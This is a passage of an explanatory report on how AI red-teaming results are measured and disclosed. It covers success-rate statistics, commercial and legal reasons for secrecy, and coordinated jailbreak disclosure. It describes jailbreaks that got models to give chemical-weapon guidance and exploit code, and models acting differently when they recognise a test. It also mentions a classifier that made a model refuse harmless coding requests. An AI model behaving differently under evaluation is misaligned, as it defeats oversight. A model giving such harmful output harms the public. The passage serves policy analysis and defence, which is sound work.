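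A red team that finds nothing has a related problem, because a clean run can't prove that the success rate is zero. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on the success rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 200 failed attempts, the 95% upper bound is about 1.5%. After ten, the rule gives 30%, but the exact figure is 26%, because the approximation is rough when n is small.

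This is less reassuring than it may sound, because if the true rate were at the upper bound, an attacker who made another n attempts would have a 95% chance of getting through. In the earlier example, the bank's 30 failed attacks after its fix are, by themselves, consistent with a success rate of up to about 10%.

The repeated-attempts formula also assumes that p is the same for every request. For example, a tester might give two models the same 100 harmful requests. Model A has a 2% chance of answering each one, while Model B always answers two and never answers the other 98.

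| Attempts per request | Requests that succeed at least once, model A (expected) | Requests that succeed at least once, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 2% |
| 200 | 98% | 2% |

Testing each request only once makes the models look identical, although they need quite different fixes. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in Llama 2. Across most of the range of randomness settings, single attempts succeeded around 20% of the time on average. But higher settings gave more of the requests a small chance of working, so repeated attempts succeeded on many more of them.

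Attempts are also often not independent. A skilled tester learns from each refusal, which may make later attempts more likely to succeed, while a company that bans suspicious accounts makes them less likely to. If a model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, repeating the prompt 200 times provides no more information than trying it once. The crowdworkers' insult template falls between identical and independent attempts, since changing the group or the letter tests only slightly different versions of one idea. If a hundred such attempts failed, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3%, but that would reveal almost nothing about other kinds of attack. Readers need to know how many attempts were made and how varied they were.

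For human experts, effort also depends on time. Several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside testing. It advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. According to NPR, SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, had four days with OpenAI's Astra and had to narrow its assessment. If another evaluator had 20 days with a different model and found more problems, it would be hard to tell how much of the difference came from the model.

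### Long conversations and agents

Many safety tests assess a model's reply to a single prompt, but real attackers can keep talking. In Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, a news report on the November paper, Anthropic warns that people get harmful information through "gradual escalation", so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. Business Standard gives Anthropic's example of a user who gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, and the purpose is clear only from the whole conversation.

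Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested leading closed models with both single prompts and longer conversations, and the two kinds of test ranked the models differently. In single-prompt tests, attacks succeeded 2.74% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and between 2.19% and 3.64% on Anthropic's Claude models, so they looked about equally resistant. In longer conversations, the rate was 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and between 11.16% and 16.20% for the Claude models. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has an interest in finding weaknesses.

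The rise may occur because longer conversations give a model more chances to fail, even if earlier turns don't make later attempts more likely to succeed. Ten independent attempts, each with a 2.74% chance of success, would have about a 24% chance of at least one success. Under Anthropic's recommended method, a model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point, so a company that uses 20-turn conversations will tend to report more failures than one that stops after five, even if their models are equally safe.

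Even the same label can mean different things in different studies. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a study of AI companions, reports attack success as "ASR@K", where K is the number of turns in a conversation. Chouldechova and colleagues use K for the number of separate attempts. Comparing K = 5 results from each kind of study would therefore mean comparing one five-turn conversation with five separate attempts.

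Longer tests also need someone to play the user. Anthropic recommends using another AI model, which can respond to what the tested model says. This is more realistic than a fixed script, but the conversation develops differently each time, and a more persuasive simulated user will probably find more failures. To repeat the test, another company would need the simulated user's model and instructions as well as the opening prompts.

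Results are even harder to compare for agents, which are AI systems that take actions with software tools. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* found that models refused fewer harmful requests when they were using tools, whatever the length or format of the prompt. A good score in a chat window may therefore not apply to the same model in a product that can browse the web or run code. CSET says that most exercises test a model in isolation, although some weaknesses appear only when it exchanges data with other services. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, told NPR that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation to the result.

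Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In a study described in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reasoned about whether they were being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI had expected them to behave better in tests. But models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so such a test might rank models fairly reliably even if its failure rates were wrong.

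Evaluators can avoid many of these problems by running the same tests on every model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that does this for dozens of models, combining four public evaluations with a new test of common jailbreak techniques. Models score higher for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. Artificial Analysis started with serious harms that nearly everyone condemns, so the index leaves out bias, manipulation and other areas where the right answer is a matter of judgement. The index is therefore a better guide to how models compare on a limited set of familiar attacks than to what a determined attacker might discover.

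### The dispute over publishing immature results

If the methods are this unreliable, publishing their results could do harm. CSET warns that people often treat red-teaming as a guarantee of safety, when it can prove only that a weakness exists. Comparisons may also make the companies that test most thoroughly look less safe, since a firm that makes 200 attempts per request will usually report a higher attack success rate than one that makes ten. A company could reasonably worry that buyers and journalists would compare the two rates without considering the number of attempts.

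Companies could instead publish early and improve their methods in public. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues for this approach to AI risk management in general. He points out that regulators of nuclear power and medicines assess a fairly specific set of risks, while the risks from AI are broad and often speculative, and mature methods could take decades to develop. He thinks companies should treat their first attempts much like early products, releasing them, noticing the problems and revising them. His main examples are commitments to add safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. He suggests that critics focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their work and whether they resolve the open questions.

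Karnofsky's argument applies more easily to red-teaming methods than to results. A company can replace a bad testing procedure, but people may keep citing a misleading success rate long after the company corrects it. Early methods can also become habits. Conley and Chang describe the single-prompt success rate as a convention in widely used safety benchmarks, even though it may not be enough to support decisions about safety.

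Still, secrecy makes bad methods harder to fix. Chouldechova and colleagues could explain the gap between 89% and 31% because the original study reported how many replies each method collected. Elsewhere, they found that definitions of success were ambiguous and that published code often left out the calculation. For their own case study they had to run new experiments, because the existing records weren't detailed enough to reanalyse.

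Red-teaming is therefore still too immature for companies to publish a success rate on its own, or for anyone to rank companies by one. This is a much weaker reason to withhold the number of attempts, the rule for success or the judge's error rate, since readers need these to work out how far to trust the result. Ganguli and colleagues published their kappa of 0.32 alongside their success rates, so readers can see how uncertain those rates are.

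## Commercial reasons: proprietary data, competition and liability

Companies also have business reasons to keep red-teaming records private. A full record could save a competitor months of work, reveal a customer's data or give an injured user's lawyers evidence. Developers have stated some of these reasons themselves, and critics and commentators have suggested others. Very few of these statements are specifically about red-teaming records.

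### What developers say, and what others say about them

The best-known statement of commercial reasons for secrecy is in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), where OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" and safety as its reasons for leaving out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. But OpenAI also released a system card with the report that described the red-teaming. The company therefore seems to have considered its training methods more commercially sensitive at the time than an outline of its tests.

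More recently, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, argued in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear "regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage, or legal liability". It gave early findings from internal red-teaming as one example of what a developer might tell a government. This is first-hand evidence of what the companies worry about, though it doesn't explain why any of them left a particular detail out of a system card. The clearest first-hand source on embarrassment is still Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, who listed it among the reasons not to share red-teaming data.

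Outsiders attribute broader motives to AI companies. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that developers publicly commit to safety but are also private companies that want to beat competitors and gain market share. In an SC Media commentary, the co-founders of AIUC, which works on insurance and standards for AI agents, write that companies often won't share exactly what went wrong if doing so might expose them to legal liability or reveal sensitive information. They were writing about real incidents, not tests, and their business would benefit from more shared data.

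Other reasons are mostly inferred from how AI companies work. They include protecting customers' data, hiding unreleased products and recovering the cost of building good tests.

### What a rival could learn from a record

Suppose a company pays virologists for six months to write 500 difficult questions and a marking scheme. A rival that obtains them gets the test for free and can also train its own model on the answers.

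Logs of successful attacks may be even more useful, because prompts that got past one model's safeguards, paired with the replies its developer wanted, could be used almost unchanged to train another model's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum expects its members to use shared findings in roughly this way, and the private sharing agreement they signed in 2025 permits them to use the findings to create artificial training data that addresses known safety gaps.

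A testing record can also reveal a company's plans. If a tester's log from March shows a model booking flights, competitors can guess what the company will launch in June. The log might also include the system's hidden instructions or show which requests its filters catch, and a rival could use this to work out part of the design. Felstead notes that joint testing raises a related problem, because access to an unreleased model may let a competitor infer market-sensitive information. Product plans only need to stay secret until launch, though, so the company can protect them by delaying publication.

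Customer data is a reason to withhold only some red-teaming logs. Testers can use made-up customers, as in the earlier bank example, so that their logs contain no real person's details. Logs become sensitive when a company copies real conversations into its tests, or when it tests a product it built for a business client under a confidentiality agreement. Even then, the company can remove the sensitive conversations and publish how many attacks it made.

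Outside evaluators keep test questions private too. The non-profit METR publishes only some of its tasks for AI agents, partly to keep the rest out of training data, because a model trained on them can score well from memory. Keeping a test set private is therefore not by itself evidence of a commercial motive. But an evaluator can still publish the number of questions, the topics, the scoring rule and a few examples, and a developer could do the same.

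### How trade-secret law favours blanket secrecy

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets US companies sue people who wrongfully take, use or disclose their trade secrets, and nearly every state has a similar law. To qualify as a trade secret, information must have economic value because others who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. Its owner must also take reasonable measures to keep it secret.

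Many parts of a red-teaming record could qualify, including knowledge of what doesn't work. A list of 40 safeguards that a company tried and abandoned might save a rival a lot of time.

Companies can easily lose this protection. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court said that an owner who discloses a trade secret to people with no duty of confidentiality loses the property right in it. In *Convolve v. Compaq* (2013), a federal appeals court ruled against a company that had described its technology to two others in meetings but hadn't confirmed in writing that the information was confidential, which their agreement required for spoken disclosures to be protected.

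A lawyer who drafts a red-teaming contract has a good reason to make everything confidential. Nobody then has to sort thousands of prompts into secret and harmless ones, or remember to label what someone said in a meeting. The company also can't take back a valuable secret once it is released, but it loses almost nothing by withholding a harmless detail such as a headcount, because the people who miss out are readers and others who run tests.

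The law doesn't require such broad terms, however. A company can take reasonable measures to protect its attack prompts and still publish how many people wrote them. Information also doesn't become a trade secret just because a company labels it one. The Act treats reverse engineering and independent discovery as lawful, so a jailbreak that any customer could easily find in the public product may not qualify. A high failure rate also fits the legal definition poorly, since most of the harm from publishing it comes from customers' reactions rather than from anything a rival could build with it.

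### Liability and embarrassment

A company that writes down a failure creates evidence that it knew about the failure. If its chatbot later gives a user the same dangerous advice that testers recorded, the user's lawyers could argue that the company knowingly released a defective product. They might also argue that four days of testing was negligent, even if that figure would be useless to a competitor.

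Keeping red-teaming records private protects a company less than it may seem to, because the other side in a US lawsuit can usually demand relevant internal documents, including unpublished test results. Publication mainly makes it easier for people to discover that they have grounds to sue. A good record may also help the company by showing that it tested carefully and fixed the problems it found. If the company makes a fix after someone gets hurt, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally prevents the injured person from using the fix to prove negligence or a defect.

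So liability is a fairly strong reason to withhold details of serious unfixed failures. It is also the reason that should worry the public most, because those are the failures users would want to know about.

Companies may fear regulators as much as private lawsuits. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that taking part in a sharing scheme should not trigger a legal duty to report, because organisations would otherwise "rationally limit what they share". This exemption could encourage companies to be more open with each other, but it would also let them discuss early warnings without telling regulators.

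Embarrassment is hard to separate from competition, because a rival's sales team could quote a published failure rate to a hospital choosing between two chatbots. The first company to publish takes the biggest risk, since buyers have nothing to compare its number with. Common reporting rules would reduce that risk, though a high rate could still be embarrassing.

### Antitrust worries

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. As Felstead explains, courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without weighing their benefits. They judge most other agreements by a "rule of reason", comparing their good and bad effects on competition.

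Felstead thinks joint red-teaming is unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns and would probably survive a rule-of-reason case. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already gives some protection to joint research, and he thinks it would probably cover rivals that design and test red-teaming protocols together under a contract. Courts would then apply the rule of reason, and companies that notified the government could limit any damages to the actual loss instead of the usual triple amount.

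But a company may avoid even a lawful arrangement if it can't be sure how regulators will react. Felstead quotes a 2024 submission to a US government agency in which Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what safety coordination the law allows. That December, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. Comments closed in May, and the agencies had not issued a replacement when *The “Safety” Cartel*, a critical newsletter article by aicentral, reviewed the dispute. That April, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said that his team was monitoring information-sharing among AI firms, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

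The dispute grew in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety work. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and some smaller technology companies worried that the waiver would strengthen the largest developers. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He was attributing a motive that the companies hadn't stated. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

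Developers don't agree that they need an antitrust waiver. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company could hold its current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind without one, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The Justice Department's antitrust head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any leading developer with a concern but said none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He was also considering whether to update the government's guidance on sharing information about cybersecurity threats to cover AI. By 7 October, AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators, but to ask for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

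An agreement to slow down AI development is much harder to defend under antitrust law than shared testing because it could restrict output. Mondaq compares exchanging model vulnerabilities and defensive techniques to sharing information about cybersecurity threats, which the US antitrust agencies said in 2014 was unlikely to cause problems if companies designed it properly. Talks about release dates or the pace of research are closer to the legal limit. Even favorable guidance from the agencies wouldn't remove every risk, since private parties could still sue. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists private litigation, trade secrets and the division of liability among the other risks of agreeing to slow down.

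Antitrust law is a poor explanation for gaps in a system card. A case under Section 1 of the Sherman Act needs an agreement, and a company that decides by itself to publish how many hours its testers worked hasn't agreed to anything with a rival. Any antitrust worries also didn't stop OpenAI and Anthropic from running their own safety evaluations on each other's public models in 2025 and publishing the findings.

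### Five firms that would all gain from sharing

Even without legal worries, a company may withhold information that would help the industry as a whole. In a simple example with illustrative numbers, five firms each decide whether to publish their red-teaming records. A firm that publishes loses 3 units, perhaps in staff time and lost advantage, while each of the other four gains 1.

Each published record creates benefits of 4 at a cost of 3, so it makes the group better off by 1. But the firm that publishes pays the whole cost and gets none of that benefit. Its result depends on how many of the others publish:

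| Other firms that publish | Result if this firm publishes | Result if it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |

In every row, a company does better by 3 if it withholds. If all five publish, each gains 1, but a lone holdout gains 4. If every company follows its own interest, nobody publishes and everyone gets 0. Felstead quotes a 2019 paper by Askell and colleagues that describes safety in AI development as such a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to.

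The result can change if firms share records only with others that share theirs. A firm that joins the other four then gets 4 − 3 = 1, while one that stays out gets 0, so all five prefer to belong. The arrangement is fragile, though, because each firm only breaks even with four members and loses 1 with three. It also leaves the public with nothing, since the firms exchange records privately.

The firms could also publish openly and threaten to stop if any other firm does. Let d be the value a firm places today on a benefit of 1 in the next round, say at its next major release. Publishing in every round is worth 1 + d + d² + ..., or 1/(1 − d). Withholding once gives the firm 4 now and 0 afterwards, so publishing is at least as good if 1/(1 − d) ≥ 4, or d ≥ 0.75. A firm that might go bankrupt before the next release, or that thinks the current race will decide everything, will probably have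 a lower d. The threat also works only if the other firms can tell when one has withheld something, which is difficult when nobody outside a firm knows what its full record contains.

Customers could change the firms' choices directly. If publishing wins a firm contracts worth more than 3, it will publish regardless of what the other firms do. Contracts worth 2 aren't enough to persuade it to publish the full record.

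A legal duty to publish works similarly, through the expected penalty. With a fine of 10 and a 25% chance of getting caught, withholding costs a purely self-interested firm 2.5 on average, so it still withholds. If the chance rises to 40%, the expected cost is 4 and the firm publishes. But if the law accepts a summary, the firm may publish only the cheapest one that complies.

The example leaves out users and researchers, who might benefit from sharing more than the other firms, and attackers, who might benefit too. It also treats the firms as equals, although a leader probably has more to lose from sharing and less to learn. Perhaps most importantly, it assigns a single loss to sharing the whole record. Publishing only the number of hours worked might mean a loss of 0.1. A self-interested firm would withhold even that without a reward or a duty to publish it, but slight pressure from customers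 would be enough to change its decision. Some gaps in system cards may exist because nobody rewards companies for filling them.

### Which parts of the record need commercial protection

The commercial reasons cover some parts of a red-teaming record much better than others:

| Part of the record | Main commercial reason to withhold it | How far the reason goes |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and threat model | It may reveal an unreleased feature. | Usually until launch. A list of the harms tested gives rivals little. |
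| Testers and their access | A rival might hire the same experts. | Not far. Companies can describe expertise and access without naming individuals. |
| Effort spent | A low figure may look bad to buyers or a court. | Hardly at all as protection from competitors. |
| Attack methods and prompts | They are expensive to produce, can help train a rival's model and may contain customer data. | Far, for full prompt sets and automated tools. Less far for a general description and a few safe examples. |
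| Results and how the company judged them | They may cause embarrassment or help a plaintiff. | Some way, for serious unfixed failures. Not far for the scoring rule or the number of attempts. |
| Fixes made | They may reveal how the safeguards and training work. | Far, for technical details. Not far for whether a fix exists and passed a second test. |

Companies' past disclosures suggest that they could share much of their red-teaming practice at low commercial risk. OpenAI has described how it chooses testers, and Google DeepMind and xAI have revealed how long outsiders had access to their models. Anthropic has published a full set of attacks, the material that companies have the strongest case for keeping secret. These disclosures may have done some commercial harm, but the companies evidently considered the risk acceptable.

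A developer could reply that those examples are too easy. Anthropic's attacks were on research models in 2022, when far less money was at stake. Companies can now use automated red-teaming in training, with one model inventing attacks while another learns to resist them. A detailed account of the testing would then reveal part of the training method, which OpenAI declined to disclose in 2023. A rival might also work out which safeguards are worth copying by combining smaller details, such as the number of attempts, the types of attack and the failure rate after each fix.

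This is a good reason to protect the attack generator, the full set of prompts and the round-by-round results, but a much weaker one for withholding the final number of attempts, the testers' level of access or the rule for counting a success. Those three facts would do little to help a competitor build a better model, and customers need them to judge how hard the testers tried to break the model.

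## Security reasons: when publishing a test could cause harm

A red-teaming record explains how to break a product, so companies have a reason to withhold parts of it apart from rivals or lawsuits. In *No Safety Without Standards*, Lee (2024) described the fear of giving adversaries "a blueprint for exploitation" as the usual reason for limiting the release of red-team data. Security covers several different worries: an attacker could copy a published attack, an attacker could learn something from a test result, and a published test could end up in training data and stop measuring what it used to.

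### Copying a published attack

A jailbreak is usually just text, so anyone who reads it can try it. The most valuable kind is a universal jailbreak, which gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so they can get help with weapons and plan attacks.

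Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking accounts for the harm that publication can cause. A technique that is already public gets the highest score for "discoverability", while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero, so publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity rating. But if a jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, Anthropic rates it as informational, however easy it is to find. For example, a jailbreak might lead a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

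An attack that works on one company's model may not work on another's. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI, the non-profit Gleave runs, tried the same attacks on four frontier models. It found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest and none for the two strongest. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe research that combined simple, already public techniques and got much the same result. Publishing an attack therefore seems most dangerous for models with weak safeguards, and the company that publishes it may not be the one harmed.

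### Results that inform an attacker

If testers publish a finding that a model reliably helps with one difficult step in making a toxin, an attacker can learn which model to ask and which step to ask about, even though the finding contains no recipe. This is an information hazard, a risk of harm that comes from spreading true information. Anthropic's decision to keep its national-security findings on Claude 2 private fits this argument.

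The test materials can be hazardous too. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) points out that others could fine-tune a model (train it further) on a dataset meant to test for dangerous abilities. Testers also develop ways to bring out abilities that a model doesn't show by default, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that methods for bringing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share.

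According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers who study how AI helps people develop weapons, or who publish the results, may also inadvertently break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. They often test whether AI helps with harmless tasks instead, such as making a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria. These results are safer to publish, but they leave more doubt about the real risk. Much of the relevant evidence is also classified, so a government expert who publicly marked a model's answer as correct could confirm a secret.

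### Test questions that end up in training data

Published tests can end up in the internet text that developers train models on. This problem, called contamination, is one reason METR keeps some of its tasks private.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents a severe case of a model reproducing public test questions. The researchers tested four base models, which continue a text and haven't yet been turned into assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and a question from a public test, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, though none were in its input. Across many runs, it reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and 85% of those in OpenBookQA, a science test. DeepSeek's base model reproduced 9% of the HumanEval problems and none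 of the OpenBookQA ones.

The researchers then counted every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and the model dropped from first of the four to last. That adjustment is harsh, because the model might have solved some of the leaked problems anyway. But the method also misses any question that a model memorised but didn't write out.

These were tests of ability, but contamination can also distort safety tests, in either direction. A model that has seen the answers to a test of weapons knowledge will look more dangerous than it is. If a developer trains a model to refuse 500 published attack prompts, the model will look safer than it is, because a new wording may still work. That training may well improve the model, but the prompts are then no longer a useful test of it.

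Secrecy slows contamination but may not prevent it. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people quickly copy new tests to code repositories and discussion forums, and even a test with restricted access can reach a model indirectly, for example when developers train the model on another model's output.

### Coordinated disclosure in computer security

Computer security has a well-established way to handle flaws that attackers could exploit. A researcher reports a flaw privately to the vendor, gives the vendor a deadline to fix it, and then publishes. The private period gives users a chance to get the fix before attackers learn about the flaw, and the deadline stops the vendor from ignoring the report indefinitely. If a flaw affects several vendors, a coordinator can contact them all and arrange a common publication date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point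 to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this kind of work since 1988.

The deadlines for fixing software flaws before they are made public are getting shorter. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, used to allow 90 days for a fix and another 30 for users to install it. It now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the vendor has fixed it, and plans to cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Anthropic will give vendors 30 days to fix serious flaws that it reports from January 2027 onward.

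Both companies argue that AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw, so secrecy protects users for less time. Some defenders object that vendors can't keep up. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that software maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up".

### Why jailbreaks are harder to disclose

Many jailbreaks work on several companies' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that organisations rarely pass reports on to others. A researcher who finds a flaw in five companies' models therefore has to contact all five, and the forms range from 7 to 53 fields. If the researcher publishes as soon as the first company fixes the flaw, attackers can use it on the other four. Software vendors that share code have the same problem, but they have an established coordinator.

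Fixes for jailbreaks are also less complete. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a jailbreak that Amazon researchers found within days of Claude Fable 5's release in June. The jailbreak got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and replies, and says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also made Fable 5 refuse harmless coding requests more often.

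If 1% of jailbreak attempts still got through and each was independent, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. So there may be no clear date when a jailbreak counts as fixed and publication becomes safe. However, Anthropic says the replies that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

Open-weight models may never get an effective fix, because the developer can't recall copies already downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that if someone announces a dangerous capability in an AI tool that is already public, there may be little anyone can do. Releasing a safer version doesn't help much, because an attacker has no reason to install it. People install software patches to protect themselves, but a model's safeguards protect other people from its user. Waiting 90 days before publishing an attack on such a model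 would give defenders some time to prepare, but the model would be just as vulnerable afterwards.

### The Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposal

Barton-Cooper has found jailbreaks in several leading models, and FAR.AI tests models for developers, so both writers know the reporting system from experience. They would also probably benefit from the system they propose, which would be more open and pay better.

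Most developers reportedly give outsiders no proper way to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting flaws or have no such program. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but he got only an automated reply.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders for some jailbreaks, but researchers have to apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) with no end date. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026), and the company handles some of them through occasional private campaigns. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the NDAs don't clearly allow a researcher to warn other affected developers. They also object that companies grade the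 severity of each jailbreak themselves, often with criteria the researcher can't see, and have a reason to grade it too low.

They ask developers to make four changes now:

- Limit NDAs to harmful outputs and full prompts. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could warn governments and other affected developers.
- Publish the criteria for a serious jailbreak, ideally with appeals to an independent expert.
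- Accept reports all year and on many kinds of harm, instead of running one- or two-month campaigns on narrow topics.
- Regularly share jailbreak data and defences with other developers, and disclose how much they use the existing sharing agreement.

Later, they want an independent clearinghouse to take over much of this work. It would check who is submitting a report, grade the jailbreak against a common standard, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The companies would have a limited time to fix the jailbreak. The clearinghouse would then help the researcher publish, pay a bounty funded by the companies, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

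This is more cautious than normal practice in computer security. Anthropic's new policy for software flaws, for example, lets the company publish full technical details 30 days after a patch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would allow researchers to describe a jailbreak only in general terms, so their approach doesn't depend on a perfect fix. The proposal would work less well for open-weight models, since even a general description might help someone attack a copy that nobody can repair.

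Companies may also worry about findings going to governments at the same time. The Amazon researchers took their findings on Fable 5 to the US Commerce Department, and the model went offline within hours, according to the Miami Herald (2026). The government had imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. It restored the model 19 days after the report, after finding that several weaker models, including a competitor's, could produce the same exploit code. An agreed way to rate jailbreaks might have prevented some of the alarm.

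Parts of the proposed system now exist. FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues built after consulting 49 experts, can send one report to several developers and coordinators. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published the first version of a common rating framework for jailbreaks that help with hacking. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* in Tom's Hardware, the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

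### How hazardous each part of the record is

The industry has already suggested what to keep secret. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published in March 2025, sorts information from biological tests, including red-teaming, by who should see it:

| Who should see it | Examples |
|---|---|
| The public | General methods, testers' expertise, models tested, example tasks, main findings, limitations |
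| Trusted governments, developers and researchers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, techniques for drawing out a model's abilities |
| Only those who need it to manage the risk | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private test sets |

Biology is one of the most dangerous areas that companies test, so information that is safe to publish there should usually be safe elsewhere. The Forum allows exceptions when a result is especially worrying.

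Attack methods and prompts are the most dangerous part of a red-teaming record to publish in full, at least until every affected company has a fix. A broad description such as "role-play over several turns" adds little risk because attackers already know the technique, but even an outline of a new technique may be risky.

Publishing a list of the harms tested carries little risk, but publishing a full threat model could help an attacker. For a biological attack, the threat model might name the pathogen, the difficult steps and the help an attacker would need, which is close to a plan.

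Results need more care. An overall success rate gives attackers little help, but they can use a finding that one model is weak on one dangerous topic to choose their target. Publishing the rule for counting a success and the judge's error rate is usually harmless. The exception is a detailed marking scheme for weapons questions, because it contains the answers.

Companies can usually disclose that a fix exists and how well it did in a second test, as Anthropic did with its 99% figure. Details of what a classifier detects could help people evade it, and publishing a list of unfixed failures would be worse.

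Publishing the number of testers and their expertise, access and time seems to carry very little risk. The Forum suggests that it may be appropriate to publish how many hours testers spent drawing out a model's abilities, though it would keep the techniques within trusted networks. Anthropic has disclosed that outside and internal teams spent "thousands of hours in total" red-teaming Fable 5's safeguards. A very low figure could be an exception, since news that two people broke a model in an hour might encourage others to try before the company has a fix.

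### Whether security is a cover for commercial secrecy

If companies withhold details mainly for security, they would omit the same kinds of hazardous details as one another, publish the harmless ones, and release more after fixing a flaw. If they are mainly protecting their reputation or commercial position, they would also omit harmless but unflattering facts and keep details secret after the danger had passed.

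The most direct comparison is *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). It checked three reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, against STREAM, a checklist of what a report should disclose about benchmark tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Two of the three researchers scored most of the tests independently, and all three then settled disagreements. They also invited the companies to object.

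All three companies had used versions of the same virology test. Google DeepMind left out the scores of human experts, which the other two included, but gave the margins of error that the others omitted. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from published research to Gemini's results on six tests, the model beat the experts on three and was plausibly level with them on the others. (For the virology test, the humans had taken a harder version.)

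A company has no security reason to leave out a number that is already public. The omission made Gemini look less capable of dangerous work, but it might have been an oversight. Reed and colleagues treat such gaps as easy to fix and don't accuse anyone of hiding information.

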